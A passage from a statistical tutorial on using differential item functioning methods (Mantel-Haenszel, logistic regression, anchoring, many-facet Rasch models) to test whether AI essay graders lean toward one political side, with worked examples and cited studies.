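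The categories also have a significance rule, which Linacre and Wright (1989) set out in *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*. For a B, delta must differ significantly from zero, and for a C, it must be significantly larger than 1 delta unit. The example criterion's delta of −1.20 differs significantly from zero, so the criterion is a B. But with 300 essays per side, the 95% interval runs from −2.08 to −0.33, which covers all three categories, so the B is only a best guess.

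Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for C often has low detection rates, even in large samples. One reason is that if the true difference is exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates will fall below 1.5, whatever the sample size.

In the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs shows how much matching can matter by comparing 745 male and 755 female students on a real 31-question mathematics test. On one question the male students did 7.6 percentage points better, but the difference within score bands was small enough for an A rating. On another the female students did only 3.1 points better, but the question was rated B after matching. According to Briggs, test developers can use A questions freely and B questions with caution, but should drop C questions unless content experts can justify them.

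Different methods can put the same data into different categories. SIBTEST also averages the gaps between groups, after correcting for error in the matching score, and its usual limit for a large difference is 0.088. Without that correction, the example's 0.097 would be a C. For logistic regression, a common measure is the increase in Nagelkerke's R², a rough measure of how much of the variation in the verdicts the model explains. Its usual limit for a moderate difference is 0.035. Adding the side to the model raises R² by only about 0.013, so the same criterion is an A. Cichrová and colleagues found such inconsistencies in simulations and propose new limits to make the methods consistent. Until testers adopt a common standard, they should choose the method and its limits before looking at the results.

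### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel assumes that the odds ratio is about the same at every level of quality. Logistic regression can test this assumption. For each criterion, the tester fits

logit p = b0 + b1·quality + b2·group + b3·quality·group,

where p is the chance of passing and group is 0 for left-leaning essays and 1 for right-leaning ones. The coefficient b1 shows how sharply the criterion separates good essays from bad ones, b2 is a constant gap between the sides, and b3 shows how much the gap changes as quality rises.

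If we code the three bands as −1, 0 and 1, the example gives b1 = 1.37, b2 = −0.51 and b3 = 0.02. The DIF is uniform, since b3 is close to zero. b2 matches the Mantel-Haenszel result, because −ln 1.67 is also −0.51.

The next example has a gap that changes direction:

| Quality band | Left-leaning essays that pass | Right-leaning essays that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Middling | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
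| Strong | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1, so the procedure detects no DIF. Logistic regression gives b2 = 0 and a b3 of −0.44 that is significant at the 5% level. The grader is either lenient toward weak right-leaning essays and hard on strong ones, or worse at telling good right-leaning essays from bad ones. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, that non-uniform DIF doesn't have to change direction. The gap may just be wider at one end of the scale.

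The tester fits three models. The first includes only quality, the second adds the group, and the third also adds the interaction between quality and group. Comparing the third with the second tests for non-uniform DIF, and comparing the second with the first tests for uniform DIF. The order matters because, in a model with an interaction, the group coefficient b2 is only the gap at quality zero, and no essay has that quality if the scale runs from 1 to 10.

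Logistic regression also works without bands, since it can use the matching score directly. It can include other variables, such as the essay's topic or length, if one side's essays are longer or cover harder topics.

### Scores with several levels

Many rubrics give 0 to 4 points on a criterion instead of a pass or fail. The simplest extension of standardization is the standardized mean difference, which replaces the gap in pass rates with the gap in average scores. If right-leaning essays score 0.3 points lower in the weak band, 0.2 lower in the middling band and 0.1 lower in the strong band, and the bands contain 50, 100 and 150 of them, the result is

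(50 × −0.3 + 100 × −0.2 + 150 × −0.1) / 300 = −0.17 points.

Mantel's 1963 test extends the significance test in the same way, and ordinal logistic regression extends the model. The ordinal model has one group effect for all levels, so b2 = −0.5 means that a right-leaning essay has 39% lower odds of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on. A single effect is wrong for a grader that withholds only the top mark from one side. The tester can check for this by turning each step into a pass/fail question, such as "4 or less than 4", and testing each step separately.

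### How well the assumptions fit AI graders

All of these methods assume that two essays with the same matching score are equal in whatever the criterion measures. This assumption fails if the rubric mixes several kinds of quality, as in the earlier example of argument and sources. One remedy is to match only on the relevant part of the rubric. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which treats AI models as the test-takers on a safety benchmark, matched them on overall score in one analysis and on separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright questions in others. Similarly, someone testing an essay grader for bias on one argument criterion could match essays on the other argument criteria.

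The methods also assume that the grader judges each criterion separately, so that once we know an essay's quality, its mark on one criterion doesn't help predict its marks on the others. Halo, where the judgment of one criterion influences the others, breaks this assumption. If bias lowers the mark on one criterion and halo spreads it to the others, the rest score (the total of the other marks) falls too, which hides part of the bias. Matching on human ratings avoids this, but a single bias can still produce flags on several criteria. Halo also makes the total look more reliable than it is, because the usual statistics treat agreement between criteria as a sign of accuracy.

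Scoring each criterion in its own call roughly halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran its graders both ways and relied mainly on separate calls for this reason. Human examiners also show halo. When Sunkavalli compared AI graders with two trained people on the same English essays, no AI grader showed more halo than the worse of the two people, although this result depended heavily on how halo was calculated.

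Each band needs enough responses from both groups. Narrow bands match essays more closely but contain fewer of them, and a band with essays from only one group adds nothing to the odds ratio. Wide bands bring back the problem of comparing essays of unequal quality. Linacre and Wright give an example with two neighboring bands that each have an odds ratio of 4. Merging them gives an odds ratio of 5, because most of the reference group was in the upper band and most of the focal group was in the lower one.

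With bands like those in the first example, the tester needs about 460 essays per side for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest B (0.43 logits). Testing ten criteria at a stricter significance level of 0.5% each raises this to nearly 780. These figures assume the essays are independent. If many share a topic, the tester needs more essays, as with matched pairs.

### How error in the matching score creates false DIF

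The most serious problem is that no matching score measures quality perfectly. If the two sides differ in average quality, error in the matching score is enough to make a fair grader look biased.

Suppose the grader passes 90% of strong essays and 40% of weak ones, whichever side they take. There are 200 strong and 100 weak essays on the left, and 100 strong and 200 weak on the right. The matching score puts 80% of essays in the correct band and 20% in the wrong one:

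| | Left-leaning essays | Right-leaning essays |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 160 strong, 20 weak | 80 strong, 40 weak |
| Pass rate in the high band | 84% | 73% |
| Low band | 40 strong, 80 weak | 20 strong, 160 weak |
| Pass rate in the low band | 57% | 46% |

The grader has no lean, but the right-leaning essays pass 11 percentage points less often in both bands. The odds ratio is 1.71 and the delta value is −1.27, which is statistically significant and falls in category B. The gap appears because more of the right-leaning essays are weak, so more weak ones end up in the high band by mistake. A third of the right-leaning essays in that band are weak, compared with a ninth of the left-leaning ones. If both sides had the same mix of strong and weak essays, the gap would disappear.

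More generally, if r is the reliability of the matching score (the share of its variance that reflects real quality) and d is the difference in average quality between the sides, essays with the same matching score still differ in real quality by about

(1 − r) × d.

If the reliability is 0.8 and the sides differ by one standard deviation, the remaining difference is 0.2 standard deviations. A larger sample makes the false result more statistically significant without reducing this difference.

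The Rasch model, in which every criterion separates good from bad responses equally sharply, is an exception. Under this model, the total score contains all the information about quality that the marks provide. Wallin and Huang explain that matching on the total then produces no false DIF if every criterion is free of DIF, even if the groups differ in average ability. But the total has to include the criterion under study, so the exception doesn't cover the rest score or a separate human rating. It also requires criteria without halo, so it is a weak justification for matching on the total from an AI grader's rubric.

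The ETS simulations in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) confirm that this matters in practice for scores with several levels. When the groups had equal ability, the significance tests performed almost identically. When the groups' abilities differed by one standard deviation and the question sharply separated strong from weak test-takers, the Mantel test and the standardized mean difference controlled false alarms much less well than SIBTEST. The problem was worse on short tests, and a ten-line rubric is a very short test.

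Testers can reduce the error in the human scores by averaging several ratings, or use SIBTEST, which adjusts for it. If two people have rated every essay independently, testers can also check how much of a gap the error explains. Sunkavalli used two raters for a related problem. On the Brazilian essays, the AI graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. When human scores contain error, regression to the mean produces this sort of pattern by itself. So on the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted by the first person's score and compared the AI graders' scores with the second person's. The difference between the two people's scores served as a placebo.

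The tester can sort the essays by the first person's rating and run the DIF analysis twice, once on the AI grader's verdicts and once on the second person's. In the example above, the verdicts of a second person who judged as accurately and fairly as the grader would show the same 11-point gap, so the tester would know not to attribute the gap to the grader.

Simulation can also set the limit for flagging a question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* generated 5,000 artificial datasets from its fitted model, with no DIF but with the real group labels. It recorded the largest statistic on any question in each dataset, and its strictest limit was the value that only 5% of these exceeded. Using the largest statistic also corrects for testing many questions at once. However, the simulation can only reproduce problems that are in the model, so if the model leaves out halo, the limit will be too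 low for a grader that has it.

### When the responses cause the flag

Even real DIF may come from the responses instead of the grader, and a study of human raters shows how hard it can be to tell which. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* (Yu, Wyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard assessment in which a clinician plays and talks with a child for about an hour and then rates specific behaviors. It compared ratings of 618 White, 87 Black and 21 Asian children on 24 items, matching the children on their overall level of autistic traits.

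They flagged three items, which covered language level, offering information about oneself, and compulsions or rituals. On these items, clinicians usually rated Black and Asian children as showing more autistic behavior than White children with similar overall levels. The effects were small, adding 0.23 points for Black children and 0.16 for Asian children on a 48-point total scale. None of the three items counts toward the score that classifies a child as autistic. Only the item on offering information would remain significant after Holm's correction for 24 tests.

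The language item shows why a flag isn't proof of biased raters. A child scores 1 instead of 0 for "recurrent grammatical errors not associated with use of dialect". Clinicians may have mistaken features of a dialect for errors, or some of the children may really have made more errors, for example because they were also learning another language. Yu and colleagues had no data on the children's languages or dialects, or on the clinicians' backgrounds, so they couldn't choose between these explanations. The clinicians' training required 80% agreement on scores, but clinicians from similar backgrounds might agree because they share a bias. AI graders might agree with one another for the same reason.

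Flags like these also don't replicate reliably. Two earlier studies of the same assessment, one with 2,458 participants and the other with 6,269, flagged the item on stereotyped language. In the first, Black children's scores on the item overstated their level of autistic traits, and in the second they understated it. Yu and colleagues didn't flag the item. The studies used different samples and versions of the test, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them was wrong. Still, a tester should confirm a flag on new responses before acting on it.

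Someone testing an AI grader can investigate a flagged item further than someone testing clinicians can. If the grader marks right-leaning essays down on "answers the strongest objection", the tester can read the essays that failed and check whether they answer it. If the flag concerns a named party, the tester can change only the name and have the AI grade the essays again, which turns the unpaired data into matched pairs.

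Human scores for the same criteria also help. The software package *aiDIF*, from causalfragility-lab, compares the DIF in human scoring with the DIF in AI scoring. If right-leaning essays are 0.6 logits behind under human graders and 0.9 behind under the AI grader, the AI has added 0.3 logits to the gap. If they are 0.6 behind under both, the AI has added nothing, and it may be either correctly scoring a real weakness in those essays or copying a human bias.

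### Chatbots as test-takers

Some recent studies of DIF and AI don't involve an AI grader. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and chatbots answer multiple-choice questions, scored with an answer key. The chatbots were the focal group and people were the reference group. The aim was to identify questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots given their overall ability, so that teachers can design exams with AI in mind.

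The team used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken and a 40-question university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. On one chemistry question about diluting and mixing solutions, 92% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 43% of the students'. On a question with a diagram of particles, 48% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 92% of the students'. Logistic regression flagged both questions for differential item functioning. Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well at applying formal rules and badly at reading diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

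The team's placebo test is also useful for testing graders. They replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students and ran the analysis 50 times per exam. Since both groups were students, every flag was a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many questions once or twice and none more than five times. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, but in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs it flagged three chemistry questions, all of which had correlations of 0.11 or less with the rest of the test. The team therefore recommends logistic regression, limited to questions with a correlation of at least 0.20.

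That advice needs some care. Mantel-Haenszel's false alarm rate was at most 10% on any question, which is about what a 5% significance level should produce. Logistic regression produced fewer false alarms partly because the team also required McFadden's R², a relative of Nagelkerke's, to increase by at least 0.035. In the three-band example the increase is about 0.009, so this rule would have missed a B. Also, 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students. The placebo groups were made up of individual students and lacked this similarity, so the real comparison may produce more false alarms than the placebo test suggests.

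To use the placebo with a grader, the tester can randomly split the left-leaning essays into two groups and test for DIF between them. A random split gives both groups the same average quality, so it won't reveal the false DIF that comes from error in the matching score. To check for that, the tester should use a second person's ratings to put more strong essays in one group than in the other.

### A proposal to test a grader across dialects

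*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026) proposes a check in which the grader is an AI. The responses are learners' written answers, and the groups are the kinds of English they use, such as African American Vernacular English or the English of second-language speakers. The concern is that the grader will underrate a correct answer because of its dialect.

Assuncao describes a design with two tests but reports no results. In the first, the grader would score every answer as it does in normal use, without a label for the learner's group. The tester would then add the labels from a separate table, match answers on human judgments of the learner's competence, calculate the standardized difference and sort the results into categories A, B and C. The second test would use matched pairs that show the same competence in different dialects. Nobody could approve the grader unless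 people had labeled the evidence, the pairs came from real answers, and neither test showed bias.

Withholding the label leaves the dialect visible in the text, which is appropriate because the test is meant to show how the grader reacts to it. The human judgments are a bigger weakness. If people also underrate answers in a dialect, the tester will match those answers with weaker ones in standard English, and a grader with the same bias will pass. Error in the human judgments could also make a fair grader fail if the groups differ in average competence. The matched pairs are a second check that doesn't depend on the bands, but someone still has to judge that the two answers in each pair show the same competence.

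## Anchors and the lean that a grader's own scores cannot show

A DIF analysis that matches essays on the grader's own total can't detect a lean that affects every criterion equally, however many essays the tester collects. To detect it, the tester needs information from outside the grader's scores.

### Why an even lean disappears

We can write the chance p that an essay passes a criterion with the lean as a separate term:

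logit p = quality − difficulty − lean × group,

where group is 0 for left-leaning essays and 1 for right-leaning ones. Suppose the lean is 0.5 logits on all ten criteria of a rubric. For a right-leaning essay, the formula becomes quality − difficulty − 0.5, which is the same as (quality − 0.5) − difficulty. The second version describes a fair grader and right-leaning essays that are 0.5 logits worse. Both versions predict the same pass rate for every essay on every criterion, so they fit any set of scores equally well. The analysis will report a difference in quality and no DIF.

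The same thing happens with leans that differ between criteria. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) give the general rule in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*. Their model's predictions stay the same if the tester adds any constant c to one group's average quality and subtracts a × c from each question's DIF effect, where a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. With three or more questions and large groups, the size of this shift, a single number, is the only thing in their model that the tester can't determine from the data.

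That number can greatly change how many people pass a test. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example with three arithmetic questions and two groups of pupils. The difficulty of the first question relative to the other two differs between the groups, so the tester can treat either the first question or the other two as the fixed point. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the second group passes the test in one and only about 10% passes in the other.

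### A lean on eight of ten criteria

A tester who matches on the total score fills in the missing number without noticing. In effect, the method assumes that the DIF averages zero over the rubric. If the grader has a 0.5-logit lean on eight criteria and none on the other two, the true average is 0.4. The analysis treats this 0.4 as a difference in quality and subtracts it from every criterion:

| Criteria with a 0.5-logit lean | Apparent lean on those criteria | Apparent lean on the clean criteria |
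|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | – |

A positive number means the grader seems harder on the right, and a negative number means it seems harder on the left. The figures are exact for a model that sets the average DIF to zero and approximate for matching on the total score.

When the grader leans on only one or two criteria, the analysis gets nearly the right answer. When it leans on eight of the ten, it looks almost fair on those eight and seems to favor the right on the other two, where it is fair. ETS's categories wouldn't reveal this either. The true lean of 0.5 logits is 1.18 delta units, which is a B, but the apparent leans are only 0.24 and 0.94 units, so all ten criteria get an A.

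### DIF as a property of pairs

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, test whether the difference in difficulty between two questions is the same in both groups. Any shift in a group's ability affects both questions equally and cancels out. They argue that it is a mistake to ask whether a single question has DIF, because the data show only how much harder one question is than another for a group, not how hard each question is.

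Ten criteria make 45 pairs. In the example, 16 of these combine a leaning criterion with a clean one, and their relative difficulty differs by 0.5 logits between the two sides. In the other 29 pairs, relative difficulty is the same on both sides. The criteria therefore fall into a cluster of eight and a cluster of two, whichever anchor the tester chooses. The tester can't tell from this which cluster is clean. If all ten criteria lean equally, there is only one cluster and no pair shows DIF.

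The usual approach can give unstable results. Bechger and Maris analyzed how 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, each with one of two kinds of schooling, answered six test questions. Three standard methods all flagged questions 14, 16, 22 and 24. After they removed 14 and 16, the same methods cleared 22 and 24 and flagged question 3, which had passed the first time. The analysis of pairs suggested three clusters: question 3 alone, 14 with 16, and 20 with 22 and 24. The flags had changed because removing questions changed the standard of comparison. Similarly, a tester who deletes a flagged criterion from a rubric may then find DIF in another criterion that the grader treats exactly as before.

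Testing pairs takes a lot of data. In the researchers' simulations of a 30-question test, samples of fewer than 500 people per group were too small to detect even moderate differences.

### Looking for an anchor in the scores

Purification is an automatic search for clean criteria. The tester first matches on the whole rubric, then drops any criteria that show DIF from the matching score and repeats the analysis until the set of dropped criteria stops changing. Suppose two of the ten criteria lean by 0.5 and the rest don't lean. The first round shows 0.4 on those two and −0.1 on the other eight. After the tester drops the two, the second round shows the correct values of 0.5 and 0.

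If eight criteria lean, the first round of purification gives −0.4 on the two clean criteria, so the tester removes them. The matching score now consists entirely of leaning criteria. In the second round, the eight leaning criteria show 0 and the two clean ones show −0.5. Purification has therefore increased the error, and the tester wrongly reports that the grader is fair on the eight and favors the right on the other two.

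Poor model fit sometimes reveals a biased anchor. Wallin and Huang explain that a single shift generally can't account for an anchor that mixes clean and biased questions, so the model may fit badly. But eight criteria with the same lean are consistent with one another, so an anchor made of them fits perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also criticize purification because the result can depend on the starting set, and because the final p-values don't account for choosing the anchor from the same data. Their method picks the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects, and gives valid p-values and confidence intervals without a known anchor. If all questions separate people equally sharply, it works whenever more than half of them are clean. If the sharpest question is twice as sharp as the least sharp, two-thirds need to be clean to guarantee success. The method can work with fewer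 clean questions when some of the DIF favors each group, but not when all of it runs in one direction. In the example with eight leaning criteria, the true leans add up to 8 × 0.5 = 4 and the false ones to 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the method chooses the false ones.

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on simulations of the same problem. When 40% of the questions favored one group, a method that starts by using all other questions as the anchor wrongly flagged up to 25% of the unbiased questions. When 60% favored that group, most of the methods treated the biased majority as unbiased, and their false alarms rose sharply.

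Strobl and colleagues regard the two readings of such data as equally valid, and recommend examining every plausible shift instead of only the best one. They score each shift with the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, which is high when a few questions have most of the DIF. With eight leaning criteria, the index peaks at 0.8 for the false answer and at 0.2 for the true one, so a tester who plots it will at least see both candidates.

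Anchors chosen from real data may still show DIF, even if they show less than the other questions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used a statistical test for DIF to choose anchors and then checked them with logistic regression. The anchors still showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages compared, against 5.6 for the other candidates. Mantel-Haenszel was little help as a second check because the languages differed so much overall that many matching bands were nearly empty. It gave no estimate for about 32% of the question-language combinations.

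### Why a political lean may affect most criteria

Exam publishers have some reason to assume that most questions are unbiased, because experts have reviewed them and DIF often comes from something specific to one question, such as Joe Montana's name. But according to Bechger and Maris, the idea that biased questions are always a minority is an opinion that data can neither prove nor disprove.

The assumption is less plausible for a political lean, because the cause is the essay's position, which is the same for every criterion in the rubric. A grader that finds arguments for rent caps more convincing will probably give essays that make them higher scores for answering the strongest objection, supporting the conclusion with evidence and reasoning clearly, so these criteria all lean in the same direction. Only more mechanical criteria, such as "states its position in the first paragraph",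 are likely to be unaffected, and a rubric for strength of argument has few of them. The halo effect spreads the lean further when the grader scores the whole rubric in one call.

So a tester who has only the grader's scores may well be in the situation where these methods fail. If they flag no criteria, the grader may be fair, or it may be biased on every criterion. If they flag a few, those may be the only criteria it scores fairly.

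### Using an outside anchor

The data leave only one number undetermined, so one outside measurement can supply it. If matched pairs show a lean of 0.5 logits on a criterion where the DIF analysis showed 0.1, the tester adds the missing 0.4 to all ten results and gets 0.5 on eight criteria and 0 on two. The estimated quality gap changes by the same amount, so if the analysis had put the right-leaning essays 0.6 logits behind, the real gap is 0.2. An error in the outside measurement would shift every result equally, so it is safer to measure several criteria with matched pairs.

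Human ratings are the most flexible anchor because people can rate any essay, but people may lean too. If the grader favors the left by 0.5 logits and the raters favor it by 0.3, comparing the two shows a lean of 0.2. If the raters instead favor the right by 0.3, the comparison shows 0.8. A tester can therefore run the analysis separately with ratings from left-leaning and right-leaning raters. A grader that favors the left even by the standards of left-leaning raters probably has a real lean. If the two analyses point in opposite directions, the answer depends on whose ratings the tester trusts.

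A lean that all the raters share remains undetected. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how strongly the errors of AI graders and human raters are correlated. Its checks can find a bias that affects some graders or raters more than others, but if a bias affects all of them equally, the method counts it as quality. The full test of the method, against a consensus of human raters, has not yet been done. Sachdeva and Boudol's human-anchored hate-speech scale also cannot detect a lean that all its raters share.

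### Answers with a known truth

Factual questions with an answer key avoid the problem of biased raters. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used such questions to check a scale of answer quality. In the main experiment, a model answered a question, read the opinions of six supposed peers and answered again. Graders then rated the same final answer with and without seeing those opinions. Seeing the opinions raised some graders' ratings and lowered others'.

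To put the graders on one scale, the researchers fixed known correct answers at a high value and known wrong ones at a low value. This works only if the graders can tell the two apart. Four small open models each rated one correct and one wrong answer to 1,500 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without the answer key:

| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Average for correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
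| Average for wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The usual technical checks on the statistical model did not reveal this weakness. They showed that the computation had settled on a stable answer, which can happen whether or not the scale measures quality.

Guerra and colleagues set their scale with ratings that graders made using the key, but the graders rated the experimental answers without it. The graders also had different instructions. They rated how truthful an answer was when they had no key, and how consistent it was with the key when they had one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the easier task. This mismatch could be serious for a test of bias, because a grader that only has to compare an answer with a key has little opportunity to lean. Its ratings could look fair with the key even if they lean without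 it. Testers should grade their anchors with the same prompt that they use for everything else.

The four models, which include Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, are also much weaker than current leading models, which would probably be better at telling right answers from wrong ones without an answer key.

For a political test, the tester can build this kind of anchor from true and false claims, half of each convenient for the left and half for the right. If the grader accepts more of the false claims that suit the left than of those that suit the right, it leans left when judging accuracy. But a grader could be even-handed about facts and still prefer one side's arguments, so this doesn't test for a lean in how it judges the strength of arguments.

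### Planted flaws and matched pairs

Planting the same flaw in essays from both sides tests whether the grader penalizes it equally, so it can reveal a non-uniform lean. A uniform lean, which shifts all of one side's scores by the same amount, can be detected this way only if the original essays are equally good. Suppose deleting the best argument lowers a left-leaning essay from 8 to 6.5 and a right-leaning one from 7.5 to 6. Both lose 1.5 points, but the half-point gap between them could be a lean or a real difference in quality.

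Matched pairs provide those essays. Since the two versions are equal by construction, the tester doesn't need to estimate their quality from the rubric, and a lean on all ten criteria shows up as 0.5 logits on each. But if the essays take opposing positions, human raters judged which pairs were equal, so a lean shared by all the raters could bias the choice of pairs. A tester who uses pairs to anchor a larger collection of real essays also has to assume that the grader leans as much on the real essays as on the pairs.

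### Why overall accuracy misleads

With outside labels, a tester can calculate how often the grader is right. One overall figure says little about a lean. Take 1,000 essays on each side, of which 600 deserve to pass:

| | Left-leaning essays | Right-leaning essays |
|---|---|---|
| Good essays that pass | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Weak essays that pass | 40 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Reported pass rate | 58% | 62% |
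| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The grader's sensitivity, the share of good essays it passes, is 90% on both sides, but its false-positive rate, the share of weak essays it passes, is 10% on the left and 20% on the right. It is right 88% of the time overall, yet its pass rates for the two sides differ by 4 points even though the sides are equally good. A much less accurate grader, which passes 75% of good essays and 25% of weak ones on both sides, is right only 75% of the time but passes 55% of the essays on each side.

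Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the formula. The error in a group's reported pass rate is

false-positive rate × (1 − true pass rate) − false-negative rate × true pass rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of good essays that fail. This comes to −2 points on the left and +2 on the right, and the difference between them is the false gap.

Equal error rates don't guarantee a correct comparison. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good essays and 20% of weak ones in both groups. If 80% of one group's essays are good and 40% of the other's are, the grader passes 76% and 48%, which shrinks the real gap of 40 points to 28.

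### A comparison that mostly disappeared

Crayton applied this to a study of how pressure affects language models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under prompts that ranged from neutral to insistent. An automatic scorer, which passed unclear cases to an AI grader, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The reference labels came from another model, Mistral Large 3.

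The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. F1 is a common summary of accuracy that combines the share of flagged responses that deserved a flag with the share of deserving responses that the scorer flagged. Most people would accept a scorer with that F1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. F1 also varied with the sample and was only 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include many hard cases.

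The more convincing evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in each of which the same model answered the same question under several prompts. The automatic scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims under a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the scorer had overstated it by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels, although one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

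The reference labels may be wrong, because they came from a model and no human labeled any responses. A second model disagreed with the first on under 5% of the matched responses, but the two could share errors. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would reduce it to zero. The false-positive rates are also very uncertain because there were only 48 responses per prompt, and the differences among them were not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The study compares prompts rather than political sides, but the formula is the same for any two groups. Someone testing a political grader can copy the design by having people label both essays in every pair, then subtracting the gap in the human labels from the gap in the grader's labels.

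### Correcting each side's pass rate

If the tester knows the error rates, a standard formula recovers the true pass rate:

(reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with error rates estimated from a set of human-labeled responses. In the example of 58% against 62%, the correction gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60% on the left and (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60% on the right. But the tester has to use separate error rates for each side. If the tester uses the average false-positive rate of 15% for both, the corrected figures are 57.3% and 62.7%, and the false gap grows from 4 points to 5.3.

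Estimating separate error rates takes many labels. When Crayton used the 48 labeled responses per prompt to correct the 11.3-point difference, the result was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. A tester needs about 200 weak essays on each side to have an 80% chance of telling a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 20%. If 40% of the essays are weak, people have to label about 500 per side, and any lean in their labels will carry over into the corrected rates.

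## Rater models that estimate each grader's lean toward each target

The tests described so far examine one grader at a time. When several graders have scored the same responses, a rater model can estimate all their severities and leans together. Researchers have long used such models to study human examiners. The models also apply to AI graders because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, established frameworks for automated scoring treat the software as another rater.

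### The four terms

The most common rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. It gives the odds that a response gets a score of k and not the next score down:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and α is the severity of the grader. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k, and it is the same for every grader. All four are in logits.

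For example, a grader of severity 0.6 scores an essay of quality 1.0 on a criterion of difficulty 0.4, using a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The terms other than the threshold add up to zero (1.0 − 0.4 − 0.6), so the odds of a 2 over a 1 are e^1.5, or 4.5 to 1, and the odds of a 5 over a 4 are e^−1.5, or 0.22 to 1. Combining all four steps gives a 5% chance of a 1, 24% of a 2, 40% of a 3, 24% of a 4 and 5% of a 5, for an average score of 3.0.

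When two graders score the same response on the same criterion, θ and δ cancel out and only the difference in severity remains. The model can therefore compare graders without estimating how good the response is.

### A term for each grader and target

To look for a lean, the tester adds a term for each combination of grader j and target m:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − δ − α_j − τ_k − β_jm.

If β is zero for every target, the grader is equally strict with all of them. A positive β means the grader is stricter with that target than its general severity predicts, which is the differential rater functioning mentioned earlier.

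Suppose β is 0.3. Since e^0.3 is 1.35, the odds of each score over the one below it are divided by 1.35, a drop of 26%. The effect on the average score depends on where the response would otherwise fall:

| Average score without the lean | Average score with the lean | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.72 | −0.28 |
| 4.48 | 4.33 | −0.15 |
| 4.79 | 4.72 | −0.07 |

The change in points also depends on the thresholds. If they were twice as far apart, the change in the middle of the scale would be 0.15 points, not 0.28. A tester should therefore use the thresholds estimated from the data for this conversion.

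Facets, a widely used program for these models, estimates the terms in two stages, according to Winsteps' manual page *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*. It first estimates quality, difficulty, severity and the thresholds, and holds them fixed. It then adds up how far a grader's scores for one target differ from what those values predict, and converts the total into logits. Linacre's *Table 13 Bias report* gives an example where a judge's nine ratings of one group add up to 40, while the model predicts 33.6. The ratings are on average 0.71 points above the prediction, which converts to 0.70 logits of extra leniency. The standard error is 0.34 logits, so the result is just significant at the 5% level.

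The second stage treats the results of the first as exact, which makes the standard errors somewhat too small. The documentation of *estimate_bias*, an R function for the same purpose, describes its p-values as a screen for leans, not as formal tests. Papers and programs differ in whether they add or subtract β, so testers should check the sign convention before reporting a direction.

### Nine graders on a human scale

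Sachdeva and Boudol used this model in their study of hate speech. Their human scale comes from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), for which 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rated 50,070 social media comments in 2019. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for violence or genocide. A Rasch model combined the answers into one hatefulness score, adjusted for how readily each person flagged comments in general.

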